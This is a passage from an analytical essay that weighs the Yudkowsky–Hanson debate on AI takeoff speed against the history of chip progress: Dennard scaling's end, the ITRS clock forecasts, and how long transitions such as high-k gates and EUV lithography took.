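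Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, during a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a measured trend may not hold once somebody changes the conditions that produced it, so a forecaster has to model the underlying causes.

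The human researchers who produced Moore's law thought at a constant speed. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer had the power of a billion human brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky found it strange that such machines should produce exactly the old rate of progress. Minds a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubted they would still take 18 months to develop each generation of chips.

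He also complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different comparison for AI. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose predictions of a new world, none of which had come true.

The end of Dennard scaling supports Yudkowsky's method of forecasting from causes rather than trends. In 2003, a forecaster who extended the trend in clock speed would have been badly wrong, while one who extended the trend in transistor counts would have been roughly right. The two had risen together for decades, and only the physics of leakage explained why they would separate. But knowing the causes can also lead to a lower forecast than the trend does. Yudkowsky used the Lucas critique to argue that a change in the causes of chip progress would speed it up, but the change in 2004 slowed it down.

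His preferred cause is also difficult to observe. He admits that nobody has measured how hard each generation of chips was to develop. Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep Moore's law on schedule, in which case the smooth curve could hide large changes in difficulty. Its investment certainly grew exponentially, so the historical doublings reflect a growing research effort as well as the time researchers had to work. The 2008 model reproduces that growth by assuming that the whole economy runs on the chips. A real AI project would need to obtain more researchers, equipment and money as well as more speed.

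Yudkowsky argued that feedback of this kind tends either to run out of improvements quickly or to explode, and that only an exact law of diminishing returns would produce steady growth. Hanson compared this to a start-up that seeks investment because sales explode in half of its mathematical models, even though few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. He also mentioned feedback loops that have existed for a long time without exploding. For example, better transport lets people trade and specialise over a wider area, and specialists then improve transport.

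The mathematics favours Hanson. Suppose chip speed rises with the square root of the researchers' accumulated time, so that s = √y. Then dy/dt = √y, which gives y = t²/4 and s = t/2, and chips gain the same amount of speed every year. Any power of y between zero and one gives similarly steady growth, so the result doesn't depend on the exact power. Yudkowsky himself told Hanson that feedback need not produce an explosion and that weak enough returns would make progress slower than before. His model reaches infinity because it assumes that Moore's law stays exponential in researchers' time.

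Each man accused the other of relying on untested assumptions. Hanson said that Yudkowsky's model left out elements found in even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers treated Moore's law as an outside trend and left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson later answered that leaving a factor out of a formal model did not mean he considered it negligible.

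### How much chip design already depended on computers

Yudkowsky's guess of 17 or 19 months started a separate argument among his readers. Tim Tyler had long maintained that Moore's law was already a self-improving process, because engineers use computers to design computers. A commenter called GenericThinker added that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many of the old machines, and that the cost would still be small compared with the company's income.

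The most informative answer came from a reader called Jed, who had worked at Intel for several years, including two in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion. A chip's speed depends on its slowest chains of circuits, which engineers find by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them use smaller safety margins. Connecting many slow machines was not a general substitute for fast ones, because few programmers could write software that used them well.

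When asked for a number, Jed estimated design and manufacturing separately. He estimated that engineers with computers from ten years in the future could go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He assumed no change in manufacturing speed. He called this assumption very conservative, but a new manufacturing process requires many physical experiments, and much of that work would not go any faster. Since the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, he expected the extra computing power to produce more radical designs without directly adding transistors.

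Jed's two estimates help reconcile the other views. Tyler was right that computers already sped up chip design, and Yudkowsky's guess of a month's difference may still have been close for transistor counts, which depend on manufacturing. Some of the replacements that chip makers needed after Dennard scaling, such as multicore processors, came largely from design, while others, such as the hafnium insulator, came largely from materials and manufacturing.

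Yudkowsky said he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulation. He asked whether Moore's law would slow down within five or ten years if Intel's engineers depended on fast serial computers, now that Dennard scaling had ended and serial speeds had stopped rising. Jed did not expect a slowdown, because programmers had learned to divide most simulations among many processors, and he thought this would work for at least another ten years. He did expect trouble with changes that broke the basic assumptions of the simulation software, since parallel programs are harder to rewrite.

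Events since then have mostly supported his view. Transistor counts kept rising through the 2010s, although Intel's pace slowed. Chip engineers evidently kept making progress despite flat serial speeds. But their total computing power also kept growing in those years, so this record does not show what would have happened without that growth.

### Premises that evidence can test

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

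| Premise | Evidence for a fast takeoff | Evidence for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable difficulty | Engineers saw the limits of voltage scaling early enough to prepare replacements | The limits surprised the people who planned around them |
| Thinking as the bottleneck | Past transitions consisted mostly of analysis and design | They consisted mostly of experiments, equipment and construction |
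| Sufficient returns | Doubling the total research effort more than doubles chip performance | Each further gain takes far more research than the last |
| Room left | Chips are still far from their physical limits | Only small gains remain |
| Need for new hardware | AI can improve a great deal on existing chips | Large improvements require better chips |

A chip technology loop can accelerate only while thinking is the bottleneck, returns are sufficient and enough room for improvement remains. If any of these conditions fails, the loop slows down. Foreseeing a limit helps only if researchers can use the warning to start work on a replacement. If AI can improve enough through software alone, a takeoff could be fast even if every chip transition stayed slow.

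## Whether the breakdown was foreseen

By the time current leakage ended Dennard scaling, engineers had known about it for thirty years. Yet in 2005, after Intel had given up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium, the industry's planners still projected 28-gigahertz processors for 2014.

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed the dispute over whether to forecast by reasoning from causes or from similar cases. He used serial processor speed as an example where reasoning from causes works, because someone who knew the physics could have worked out that speeds would stop rising around 2005.

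One reader suspected hindsight, and argued that the case would count as a success only if nearly all experts who reasoned from causes had predicted the break and had not wrongly predicted it earlier. Muehlhauser asked a researcher, Sebastian Nickel, to review the industry's old forecasts, and Nickel reported his findings in comments under the post.

### Thirty years of warnings

In their 1974 paper, Dennard and his colleagues told designers to "accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". Subthreshold current is current that leaks through a transistor when it is switched off. Dennard's group worried mainly about memory chips, which store each bit as a small charge that can drain away.

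In 1995 Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and concluded that neither this problem nor tunnelling through the gate insulator would cause much trouble before 2004. Nickel calls the time frames he found for the leakage problems "quite accurate". In this case the accuracy is partly a coincidence, because 2004 was the last year the guidelines covered, and Davari, Dennard and Shahidi did not predict that the problem would become unmanageable the year after.

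Other warnings had no date. Jan Rabaey wrote in his textbook on chip design that power was becoming the dominant concern and that "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner" to relieve it. Nickel found the same sentence in the 1995 and 2003 editions. Clock speeds kept rising for almost ten years after the 1995 edition.

The most detailed warnings came from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Every two years, chip makers, suppliers and academic researchers agreed in it on what the industry would need over the next fifteen years. According to Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 839 experts contributed to the 2001 edition. The experts filled in tables with a value for each requirement in each year, and coloured a cell red if nobody knew how to achieve that value in manufacturing. They called the red cells the Red Brick Wall.

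In 1999 the ITRS experts warned that the wall could block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they brought the date forward to 2003. In the foreword to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), they wrote that most of the red areas were within five years' reach. They also expected new materials to keep the existing type of transistor going for another five to ten years.

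Those who predicted a wall had good timing but were wrong about which trend would stop. They expected the wall to threaten Moore's law, but transistor counts went on doubling after 2005 while clock frequencies levelled off. Andrew Grove, Intel's chairman, also focused on the transistor count. Kim, Austin, Blaauw and colleagues (2003), in *Leakage Current*, report that he named leakage at a 2002 conference as a limit on future integration, meaning how much fits on one chip. Intel nevertheless kept Tejas, its next high-frequency processor, in its plans until May 2004.

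The industry also paid a lot of attention to current leaking through the gate insulator, which engineers later reduced. Two magazine articles from 2000 that Nickel read emphasised this leak. The 2001 roadmap suggested that chips might need a new insulating material by around 2005, and Intel introduced one in 2007. Nobody had a comparable replacement ready for the part of the transistor where current leaks from source to drain.

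A software developer replying to Muehlhauser's post recalled that people in his circles had thought it obvious that clock speeds would stop rising in the single-digit gigahertz range, because light travels only 15 centimetres during one cycle of a 2-gigahertz chip. If he remembers correctly, they predicted the limit but not its cause, since leakage and heat stopped the increase first. Another commenter recalled that in 2004 IBM planned to reach at least 5 gigahertz and that the trade press talked loosely of 10 or 20.

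### Forecasts of clock frequency

Until 2000, the ITRS experts assumed that the maximum clock frequency would double with each generation. Faster transistors accounted for a factor of 1.4, and splitting instructions into shorter steps accounted for another 1.4. Kahng, who co-chaired the group responsible for these figures, writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the group dropped the second factor in 2001 because it saw that a clock cycle was approaching a floor of about 12 delays of a basic circuit. From then on, frequency was to rise only as fast as transistors improved. The group planned for transistor delay to fall by about 14.7% a year, which makes transistors 17% faster each year (1/0.853 = 1.17).

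The near-term figures rose faster than that. A table in Kahng (2002), *ITRS-2001 Overview*, projects clock speed rising from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007, an average of 26% a year. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, interviewed DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who had worked on the roadmap since 2005. DeBenedictis compared what each later edition had projected for about the time of the interview with the processors then on sale.

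| Edition | Year forecast | Projected clock | Actual clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| 2003 | 2013 | 22.9 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| 2005 | 2014 | 28.4 GHz | 4.0 GHz |
| 2007 | 2014 | 7.9 GHz | 4.0 GHz |

The 2001 forecast was nearly right for three years. The long-range forecast barely changed between the 2003 and 2005 editions, even though Intel cancelled Tejas and its 4-gigahertz Pentium in between. The 2003 edition predicted 33.4 gigahertz for 2015, which implies about 28 gigahertz for 2014, almost the same as the 2005 edition's figure for that year.

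The 2007 semiconductor roadmap cut its forecast for growth in clock frequency to about 8% a year, from the 17% a year through 2022 forecast in the 2005 edition. It was also the first edition to list a chip's maximum power as a limit on its clock frequency. It put that maximum at about 120 watts in one chapter and 200 in another. Earlier editions had mentioned heat, but only as a reason not to split instructions into even more steps.

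Nickel found this omission very puzzling, and a lack of knowledge does not easily explain it. If the same circuits switch at the same voltage, a chip at 28.4 gigahertz uses about seven times as much power as one at 4 gigahertz, or about 920 watts instead of 130. Lower voltages could have offset some of this increase, but the roadmaps up to 2005 were also far too optimistic about voltage.

In the 2011 edition, growth fell again, to about 4% a year. The table shows what each rate would have meant for a chip that started at 4 gigahertz in 2005.

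| Yearly growth | Clock in 2014 | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 16 GHz | 4.4 |
| 8% | 8 GHz | 9 |
| 4% | 5.7 GHz | 18 |

Even the lowest rate is too high. At each revision, the experts lowered the slope of the curve and kept it rising.

### Forecasts of leakage power

Researchers made the opposite mistake about leakage. In 2000, Butts and Sohi wrote in *A Static Power Model for Architects* that leakage would reach half of a chip's total power within three generations. In December 2003, Kim and colleagues used ITRS figures to project that leakage would exceed the power used for switching once features shrank below 65 nanometres. They also cited a projection that leakage would account for 70% of the power used by on-chip memory at 70 nanometres.

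These forecasts followed the trend in leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage was about 0.01% of switching power at a feature size of one micrometre and roughly 10% at 100 nanometres. That is a thousandfold rise in about seven generations, or a factor of 2.7 per generation. If that rate had continued, leakage would have reached 27% of switching power after one more generation, 73% after two and about 197% after three.

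Leakage's share of chip power did not keep growing. Ho et al. cite a 2013 study that found most power still went into switching, and a 2014 chip design in which leakage took less than 2% of the energy. That design was a small machine-learning accelerator, so leakage may take a larger share in a general-purpose processor.

In the 2010s, a new type of transistor called the FinFET reduced leakage. Its channel between source and drain is a thin upright fin, which the gate controls from several sides. According to Ho and colleagues, 80 billion transistors of the older type would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of FinFETs could leak as little as 0.01 watts. They took the second figure from a transistor designed for very low power, so the gain in an ordinary fast processor is smaller.

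Designers had also stopped pursuing speed at the old rate. Kahng recalls that when the ITRS experts cut the growth of clock frequency in 2007, they could also reduce the planned yearly gain in transistor speed from 17% to 13%, which made leakage easier to control. The forecasts of a 28-gigahertz processor and of a chip that wastes most of its power on leakage were therefore wrong for the same reason. Both assumed that engineers would keep making transistors faster in the old way, but engineers foresaw the leakage and gave up speed to avoid it.

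The 2001 roadmap contained both errors. One table projected that clock frequencies would quadruple by 2007, while the design chapter projected that by about 2012 only 2% to 6% of a chip's logic could be switched on at a time. In 2011, Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues projected that 21% of a chip would have to stay switched off in the 22-nanometre generation, which arrived in about 2012, and more than half at 8 nanometres.

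### Predictions or targets

The ITRS may not have meant its clock figures as predictions. Its experts wrote in 2001 that they had compiled the roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", by asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. They called it a serious mistake to treat every number as sure to happen. But the foreword to the same edition describes the roadmap as a document that "predicts the main trends" for the next fifteen years. The same words appear in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005), so readers had some reason to take the figures as forecasts.

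The best evidence that the group's forecasts were targets comes from inside the group. Kahng admits in a footnote that the clock frequencies of products were already visibly flattening by 2007. The group still forecast 8% growth, because it feared that a forecast of no growth would stall research that makers of other kinds of chips needed. To keep power constant in its model, it had to assume that the share of circuits switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year, an improvement Kahng calls "magic".

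Nickel wrote to several people in the industry to ask whether the roadmaps had failed to predict the breakdown or had just set ambitious goals until failure was inevitable. Only Dennard answered. He declined to separate wishful thinking from hard facts, but added that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". He thought Texas Instruments had quit too early.

Dennard's remark is about bets, and a sensible bet can differ from the most likely outcome. Suppose that preparing for a faster generation that never arrives costs a company $1 billion, and that failing to prepare for one that does arrive costs it $10 billion. The company should prepare whenever it thinks the chance of arrival is above 1 in 11. A roadmap written for such companies can reasonably include figures that its contributors expect to miss. But anyone who copies those figures into a forecast of AI progress will be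 too optimistic.

DeBenedictis doubts that everybody understood the roadmap's figures as targets. Muehlhauser asked him about the usual account, that the industry anticipated the power problem and moved to multicore chips to keep up the pace of progress. DeBenedictis replied that the industry had been telling customers to expect faster clocks, that customers refused to accept ever hotter processors, and that the roadmap caught up several years later. The timing of the roadmap's revisions fits his account, although Intel, at least, had changed course well before then by dropping its Tejas processor.

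Reasoning from causes did not succeed by the standard of Muehlhauser's sceptical reader. Nickel found many warnings that progress might stop between 2003 and 2005, but nobody who predicted that it would. The people who understood the causes best had known about the obstacle for decades and knew roughly when it would become serious. They could not tell which trend would break or when, because they did not know which workarounds would succeed in time.

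### Extending one curve, or assuming a stall

Some forecasts of fast AI progress extend a single hardware curve past the point where AI takes over research, as Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar does. Their results depend heavily on which curve they extend. A forecaster in 2005 might have expected AI researchers to arrive in 2014 and to think at a speed proportional to clock speed. Using the roadmap's clock speed projection, this forecaster would have overestimated their speed by a factor of seven, so work expected to take them a year would have taken seven. A colleague who used transistor counts to estimate how many such researchers could run at once would have been much closer.

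Even a forecast that extends the right curve depends on other trends continuing. The ITRS clock forecast assumed that transistors would keep getting faster, which required voltages to keep falling. Automated research would affect these trends differently. It might quickly produce better designs for parallel processors but do little for clock speed without a better transistor.

A forecast that assumes a stall has the same weakness. Suppose somebody read about the Red Brick Wall in 2001 and concluded that chips would stop improving in 2005. The warning had an excellent justification in physics, but transistor counts kept doubling every two to two and a half years and grew 12- to 23-fold between 2005 and 2014. This forecast would therefore have missed by more than the 28-gigahertz forecast did.

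Similar warnings have continued. In 2015 the ITRS experts expected transistor gates to stop shrinking in 2021, a decade sooner than they had expected in 2013. By 2021 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already declared Moore's law finished, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* notes that he still calls it dead. Computing per dollar has nevertheless kept rising, largely because of Nvidia's chips.

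Part of the disagreement is about what Moore's law means. DeBenedictis points out that Gordon Moore's 1965 article also described smaller circuits running faster at the same power per unit area, which is close to Dennard's later rule. He told Muehlhauser that, by that definition, any processor that needs a heat sink already violates Moore's law. Someone who predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2005 was right by that definition but not by the usual one.

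A physical limit gives good reason to expect a stall only in the quantity it restricts. A forecaster who predicts a slow takeoff from such a limit also has to show that AI research depends on that quantity and that no workaround will be ready in time. Early warning of a limit doesn't establish whether a workaround will be ready. It gave engineers time to develop a new gate insulator, but even after thirty years they had no transistor that could keep clock speeds rising.

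## How long past chip technology transitions took

Intel began looking for a new gate insulator in about 1996 and sold its first processors with one in November 2007. The argument for a slow takeoff assumes that replacing a basic chip technology takes a decade or more, so it relies on cases like this. But Intel introduced five new generations of chips while it was working on the insulator.

### Nine transitions and their dates

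The table shows when each technology was first demonstrated, when a leading company decided to develop it, when the first volume product appeared, and when the technology became common.

| Transition | First demonstration | Decision to develop | First volume product | Wide adoption | Years from demonstration to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar to CMOS chips in mainframes | 1963 | about 1990 | 1994 | late 1990s | 31 |
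| Single-core to multicore processors (Intel) | about 1996 | by 2004 | 2005 | about 2007 | 9 |
| Graphics chips (GPUs) for general computing | about 2002 | about 2004 | 2006 | after 2012 | 4 |
| High-k metal gates | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | about 2011 | 4 |
| FinFET transistors | 1989 | 2000s | 2011 | about 2015 | 22 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1985 | 1997 | 2019 | about 2021 | 34 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 1988 | 2017 | 2022 | from 2025 | 34 |
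| Backside power delivery | about 2022 | 2021 | 2025 | not yet | 3 |
| High-NA lithography | 2024 | 2016 | 2026 | not yet | 2 |

The oldest case, IBM's switch from bipolar to CMOS mainframes, is the most similar to the end of Dennard scaling because heat forced it. Bipolar transistors are fast but draw current even when they are not switching, and by the 1980s IBM needed water to cool its largest machines. CMOS circuits pair two types of transistor so that current flows mainly during switching. An engineer at Fairchild Semiconductor had described them in 1963, and makers of watches and calculators used them long before IBM sold its first CMOS mainframes in 1994. The new machines were slower than the bipolar ones until about 1998. IBM could switch because other industries had spent thirty years improving a cooler technology, whereas chip makers in 2004 had no such substitute for CMOS.

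In *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, James names three transistor changes that kept Moore's law going after Dennard scaling failed: high-k metal gates, FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate completely surrounds the channel, so it controls leakage better than the gate in a FinFET. Samsung began producing gate-all-around transistors in 2022. Intel uses them in its 18A process, and TSMC scheduled volume production of its own version for the end of 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

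Backside power delivery moves the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* (Fan, 2026) reports that all three companies are betting heavily on it. Intel already ships chips with it (Sean, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, 2026). TSMC expects to start volume production around the end of 2026, and the first chips should follow about a year later (IT之家, *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*, 2026). Only AI companies want the technology so far, because it requires extra design work and mainly benefits large chips that use a lot of power.

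High-NA lithography is an improved form of extreme ultraviolet lithography whose optics accept light from wider angles and can therefore print finer patterns. Cutress saw the first machine at an Intel factory in April 2024, just after its installation (*Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, 2026). In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel was using such machines in volume production (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Intel uses them for only some layers of some laptop processors, and it can print the same layers with the older machines. In September, ASML (2026) reported that Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA machines, including test wafers. The industry is still working on the larger masks it wants for later use.

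### High-k metal gates

*The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), written by Intel engineers, describes how the company replaced the silicon dioxide under the transistor gate. By 2003 that layer was down to 1.2 nanometres, or about five atoms. Electrons had begun to leak noticeably through it in chips from 2001, and two years later the leak was about 100 times as large. Intel did not make the layer thinner for its next generation of chips.

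The company and its main competitors had foreseen this in the mid-1990s and started looking for a "high-k" insulator, one with a high dielectric constant. Intel's researchers studied oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum. They built simple capacitors instead of transistors to get results quickly, and charged and discharged them repeatedly.

For two years every material performed badly. Charge got stuck where the insulator met the gate, so the capacitor needed a different voltage in each cycle. This happened because both of the researchers' methods for making the insulator left small gaps and pockets in its surface, where charge collected. They switched to atomic layer deposition, a new technique that builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, and the hafnium and zirconium materials became much more stable.

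Transistors made from these materials had two more problems. They needed too much voltage to switch on, and current moved through them slowly. Other companies had the same trouble. Intel's team used experiments and physical models to trace both problems to the silicon gate on top of the insulator. The new insulator contains pairs of opposite charges, and their vibrations disturbed the electrons in the channel. Simulations indicated, and experiments confirmed, that a metal gate would block this effect, because metal can hold hundreds of times more electrons than silicon.

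Intel then needed two metals, one for each type of transistor in a CMOS circuit. None of the metals it tried had exactly the right electrical properties, so its researchers had to learn how to adjust them. Universities worked on the same problem. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) describes a centre at North Carolina State University whose researchers came from 14 universities and evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulator and gate. According to its director, the centre was pivotal in identifying hafnium oxides as the best candidates.

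Intel had good transistors of both types in mid-2003, but it had made them with an older manufacturing process and had not yet put both types on one wafer. The standard process also heats the wafer after the gate is in place, and many metals cannot withstand that heat. Intel chose to add the metal after the heating, which many competitors considered too difficult. Others tried to turn the silicon gate into a metal compound, but nearly all of them had given up by late 2006.

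By late 2004 Intel had enough data to commit its whole next generation of processors to the new gate. Test memory chips with more than a billion transistors worked in January 2006, and the first processors a year later. Two factories began volume production in the second half of 2007. As late as April of that year, Semiconductor Digest's *Re-enabling Moore's Law with re-engineered gate stacks* (2007) found little agreement in the industry about which hafnium compound or which metal to use.

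Intel spent about seven of the eleven years finding materials that worked, another year and a half checking that it could build the transistors at the required size, and about three years on test chips, reliability and factories. It spent hardly any of this time waiting for demand, because the old insulator was already draining laptop batteries.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the light used in the most advanced earlier machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

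Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, printed the first pattern using extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1985. Kinoshita (2005) recalls that when he presented it the following year, the audience thought it was "a big fish story". *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024) describes a similar reaction in the United States. Bell Laboratories proposed research on the method to the government in 1986, and the reviewers replied that chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres (100 nanometres). Intel was mass-producing 90-nanometre-generation chips 17 years later.

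Early results with EUV were promising. According to *EUV Lithography* (Naulleau, 2019), researchers at AT&T had printed 50-nanometre features by 1990. But chip makers need machines that print many wafers an hour, and in 1997 a task force of the US industry consortium SEMATECH ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays sent through a mask held very close to the wafer, electron beams and ion beams. None of these three became a standard way of making chips. X-ray masks needed details as fine as those on the finished chip, and the particle beams were too slow. Canon stopped its X-ray work in 2001, and Nikon stopped its electron-beam work in 2005.

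The US Department of Energy had meanwhile stopped funding EUV research because of budget cuts. Intel led a group of companies that took over in 1997 and committed $250 million to the national laboratories doing the work. ASML began its own programme in the same year. The goal of both the American and the Japanese programmes was to have machines ready for factories in the mid-2000s.

ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006. The main problem then became the light source, which creates plasma by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin per second, hitting each one twice. According to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, the supplier, Cymer, was promoting a rather unstable 30-watt source in 2007 and first showed how to reach 250 watts in 2014. At 250 watts, a machine could print 125 wafers an hour, according to ASML's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). If output is proportional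 to power, 30 watts would have allowed only 15 wafers an hour.

Chip makers could wait because they had found another way to print smaller features. Under the industry's roadmap, a new kind of lithography had to be ready by 2005 to keep up with Moore's law, but engineers extended the older deep ultraviolet machines, partly by printing a layer in several passes. This was slow and expensive. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and 9 with EUV. But the approach worked, and VerWey writes that it reduced the urgency of EUV research from the early 2000s. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

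Samsung received the first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, but chip makers did not sell products made with EUV until nine years later. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's EUV programme, says this was because the machines were not productive enough to be affordable and because chip makers had to adapt their masks, coatings and design software, where each change affected the others. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested $6 billion in ASML in 2012 to help finish the work. TSMC began volume production in the second quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019). Benschop said his prediction of 2006 had been 13 years too early.

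ASML then had to build enough machines, each with about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. By the end of 2021, customers were using 127 of the latest type. When ASML wanted to raise production from 40 to about 60 a year in 2022, its main difficulty was getting its suppliers to expand.

Of the 34 years between Kinoshita's pattern and volume production, researchers spent about 12 showing that the method could work and finding companies to pay for it. They took 9 more to build a complete prototype and another 13 to make it fast and reliable enough for a factory. Most of the delay came after researchers knew the principle was sound, whereas the longest stage for the new gate was the search for something that worked.

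### Latency and throughput

Even when each transition takes a long time (high latency), many can finish in a given period (high throughput) if they overlap.

Suppose each transition takes 15 years and researchers start a new one every 3 years. The first finishes in year 15. From then on, another finishes every 3 years, with five in progress at any time. Chip makers can then improve their products every 3 years, even though each improvement takes 15 years to develop.

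Intel's slides list a new manufacturing process every two years from 1997, with copper wiring arriving in 2001 and the high-k metal gate in 2007. Intel put the five processes from 1997 to 2005 into production while it was working on the gate.

A stall occurs only if an old method reaches its limit before a replacement is ready. If a transition takes L years and work on it begins W years before the limit, the stall lasts L − W years, or zero if W is larger than L. Replacing the gate insulator took 11 years, and researchers began about 7 years before the old one stopped getting thinner in 2003. The stall lasted about 4 years and affected only the insulator's thickness, while transistors kept shrinking in other ways.

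EUV arrived 14 years after the roadmap's 2005 deadline, but chipmakers kept making progress with older machines. The slow-takeoff argument is therefore wrong if it treats the length of a transition as the length of the pause in progress. The important exception is clock speed, which has stalled for more than twenty years because there is still no replacement transistor that would let it rise again.

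New generations can also arrive on time and bring smaller gains. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) shows that the cost of a transistor followed Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012 and then began to level off. Chip makers needed many extra printing steps while EUV was late, which may have contributed, although chips also became more complex in other ways. Chen (2026), in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*, reports that TSMC is still on schedule to begin trial production of its next major process in 2027 and volume production a year later. TSMC expects this process to use up to 23% less power at the same speed than N2P, the process it scheduled for 2026, whereas one generation under Dennard scaling cut the energy of each switching event by 64%.

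Latency matters more for recursive self-improvement than for Moore's law. In the 15-year example, an AI system that starts a new transition today can't run on the resulting chips until 15 years from now. It gets better chips every 3 years in the meantime, but those come from ideas that other researchers had before it existed. The AI could get results sooner by helping with transitions that are already close to production. If it made every stage twice as fast, a transition with 3 years left would finish in 18 months, while a new one would still take 7.5 years. The first effects of automated research on chips would then come mainly from finishing transitions that human researchers had begun.

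### How far the dates can be trusted

The durations in the table range from 2 to 34 years, and much of this variation comes from the choice of starting point. The length of the two transitions described above can be measured in several ways.

| Starting point | High-k metal gates | EUV lithography |
|---|---|---|
| First research or first pattern | 11 years (from 1996) | 34 years (from 1985) |
| Organised development effort | 9 years (from 1998) | 22 years (from 1997) |
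| Working prototype | 4 years (from 2003) | 13 years (from 2006) |
| Decision to use it in a product, or first production machine | 3 years (from 2004) | 6 years (from 2013) |

Starting the clock earlier can therefore make a transition look four or five times longer. Even the participants disagree about when they began. The article by Bohr and his colleagues dates the search for a high-k insulator to the mid-1990s in its text and to the late 1990s in its timeline. Physics Today says Intel began in about 1996, while Semiconductor Digest reported in November 2003 that Intel's dedicated team had been working for five years.

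The length of a transition also depends on what counts as its end. The transition to high-NA lithography took two years only if using it for a few layers of some processors counts as finishing. Its development goes back at least to 2016, when ASML bought a stake in the optics division of its supplier Zeiss to pay for the new mirrors. In 2022 ASML expected volume production in 2025, so the machine was about a year late, a much shorter delay than that of the first EUV machines. It could reuse the light source and much of the factory technology that had caused the earlier delays.

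Another weakness is that the table includes only technologies that succeeded. X-ray lithography, for example, would have no end date. Leaving out failures makes transitions look more certain than they were, since a forecaster who trusted the experts in 1997 would have picked the wrong technology. It does not necessarily make transitions look shorter, because companies worked on the rival methods at the same time. The failures cost a lot of money but did not have to delay the method that worked. The omission is more serious when every candidate fails. Work on a transistor that would let voltages fall again belongs in the table, because it has gone on for more than twenty years without producing a product.

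The long durations also include years when nobody was in a hurry. FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors existed in laboratories in the late 1980s, but ordinary transistors were still improving, so manufacturers had no reason to pay for more complicated ones. Mainframe makers were likewise in no hurry to adopt CMOS before heat became a problem. Early EUV researchers struggled to get funding, and even in 2001 ASML gave its prototype only a small team and modest resources. These periods are weak evidence of how long a determined effort would take.

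The later stages are better evidence, because by then companies had money and strong reasons to finish. Intel had committed its next processors to the new gate and still needed three years. By 2012 the three largest chip makers were paying ASML to speed up EUV, and the work still took another seven years. More money could not replace the cycle of building a machine, running wafers through it and correcting what went wrong.

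Evidence from hurried efforts suggests that it takes about 3 to 13 years to get from a working prototype or a firm decision to volume production. New transistor parts that fit into existing factories took about 3 to 5 years. EUV, which needed an entirely new type of machine, took 13 years from its first prototypes. If researchers must first find a material that works, that could add about 7 years, based on the high-k search, and they may not find one at all, as the search for a low-voltage transistor shows. To complete even a 3-year transition within six months, AI would have to make the whole process six times faster, including test runs and factory work.

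## How far AI could shorten a chip technology transition

In December 2025, AI agents turned a 219-word description of a processor into a complete layout in 12 hours. But a layout is still far from a product, and a change in basic chip technology also takes years of laboratory and factory work. How much AI could shorten a transition depends on how much of that work it can speed up or avoid.

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes chip design as mainly an intellectual task and manufacturing as mainly a physical one. The table divides the two into seven stages.

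| Stage | Work | What sets the minimum time |
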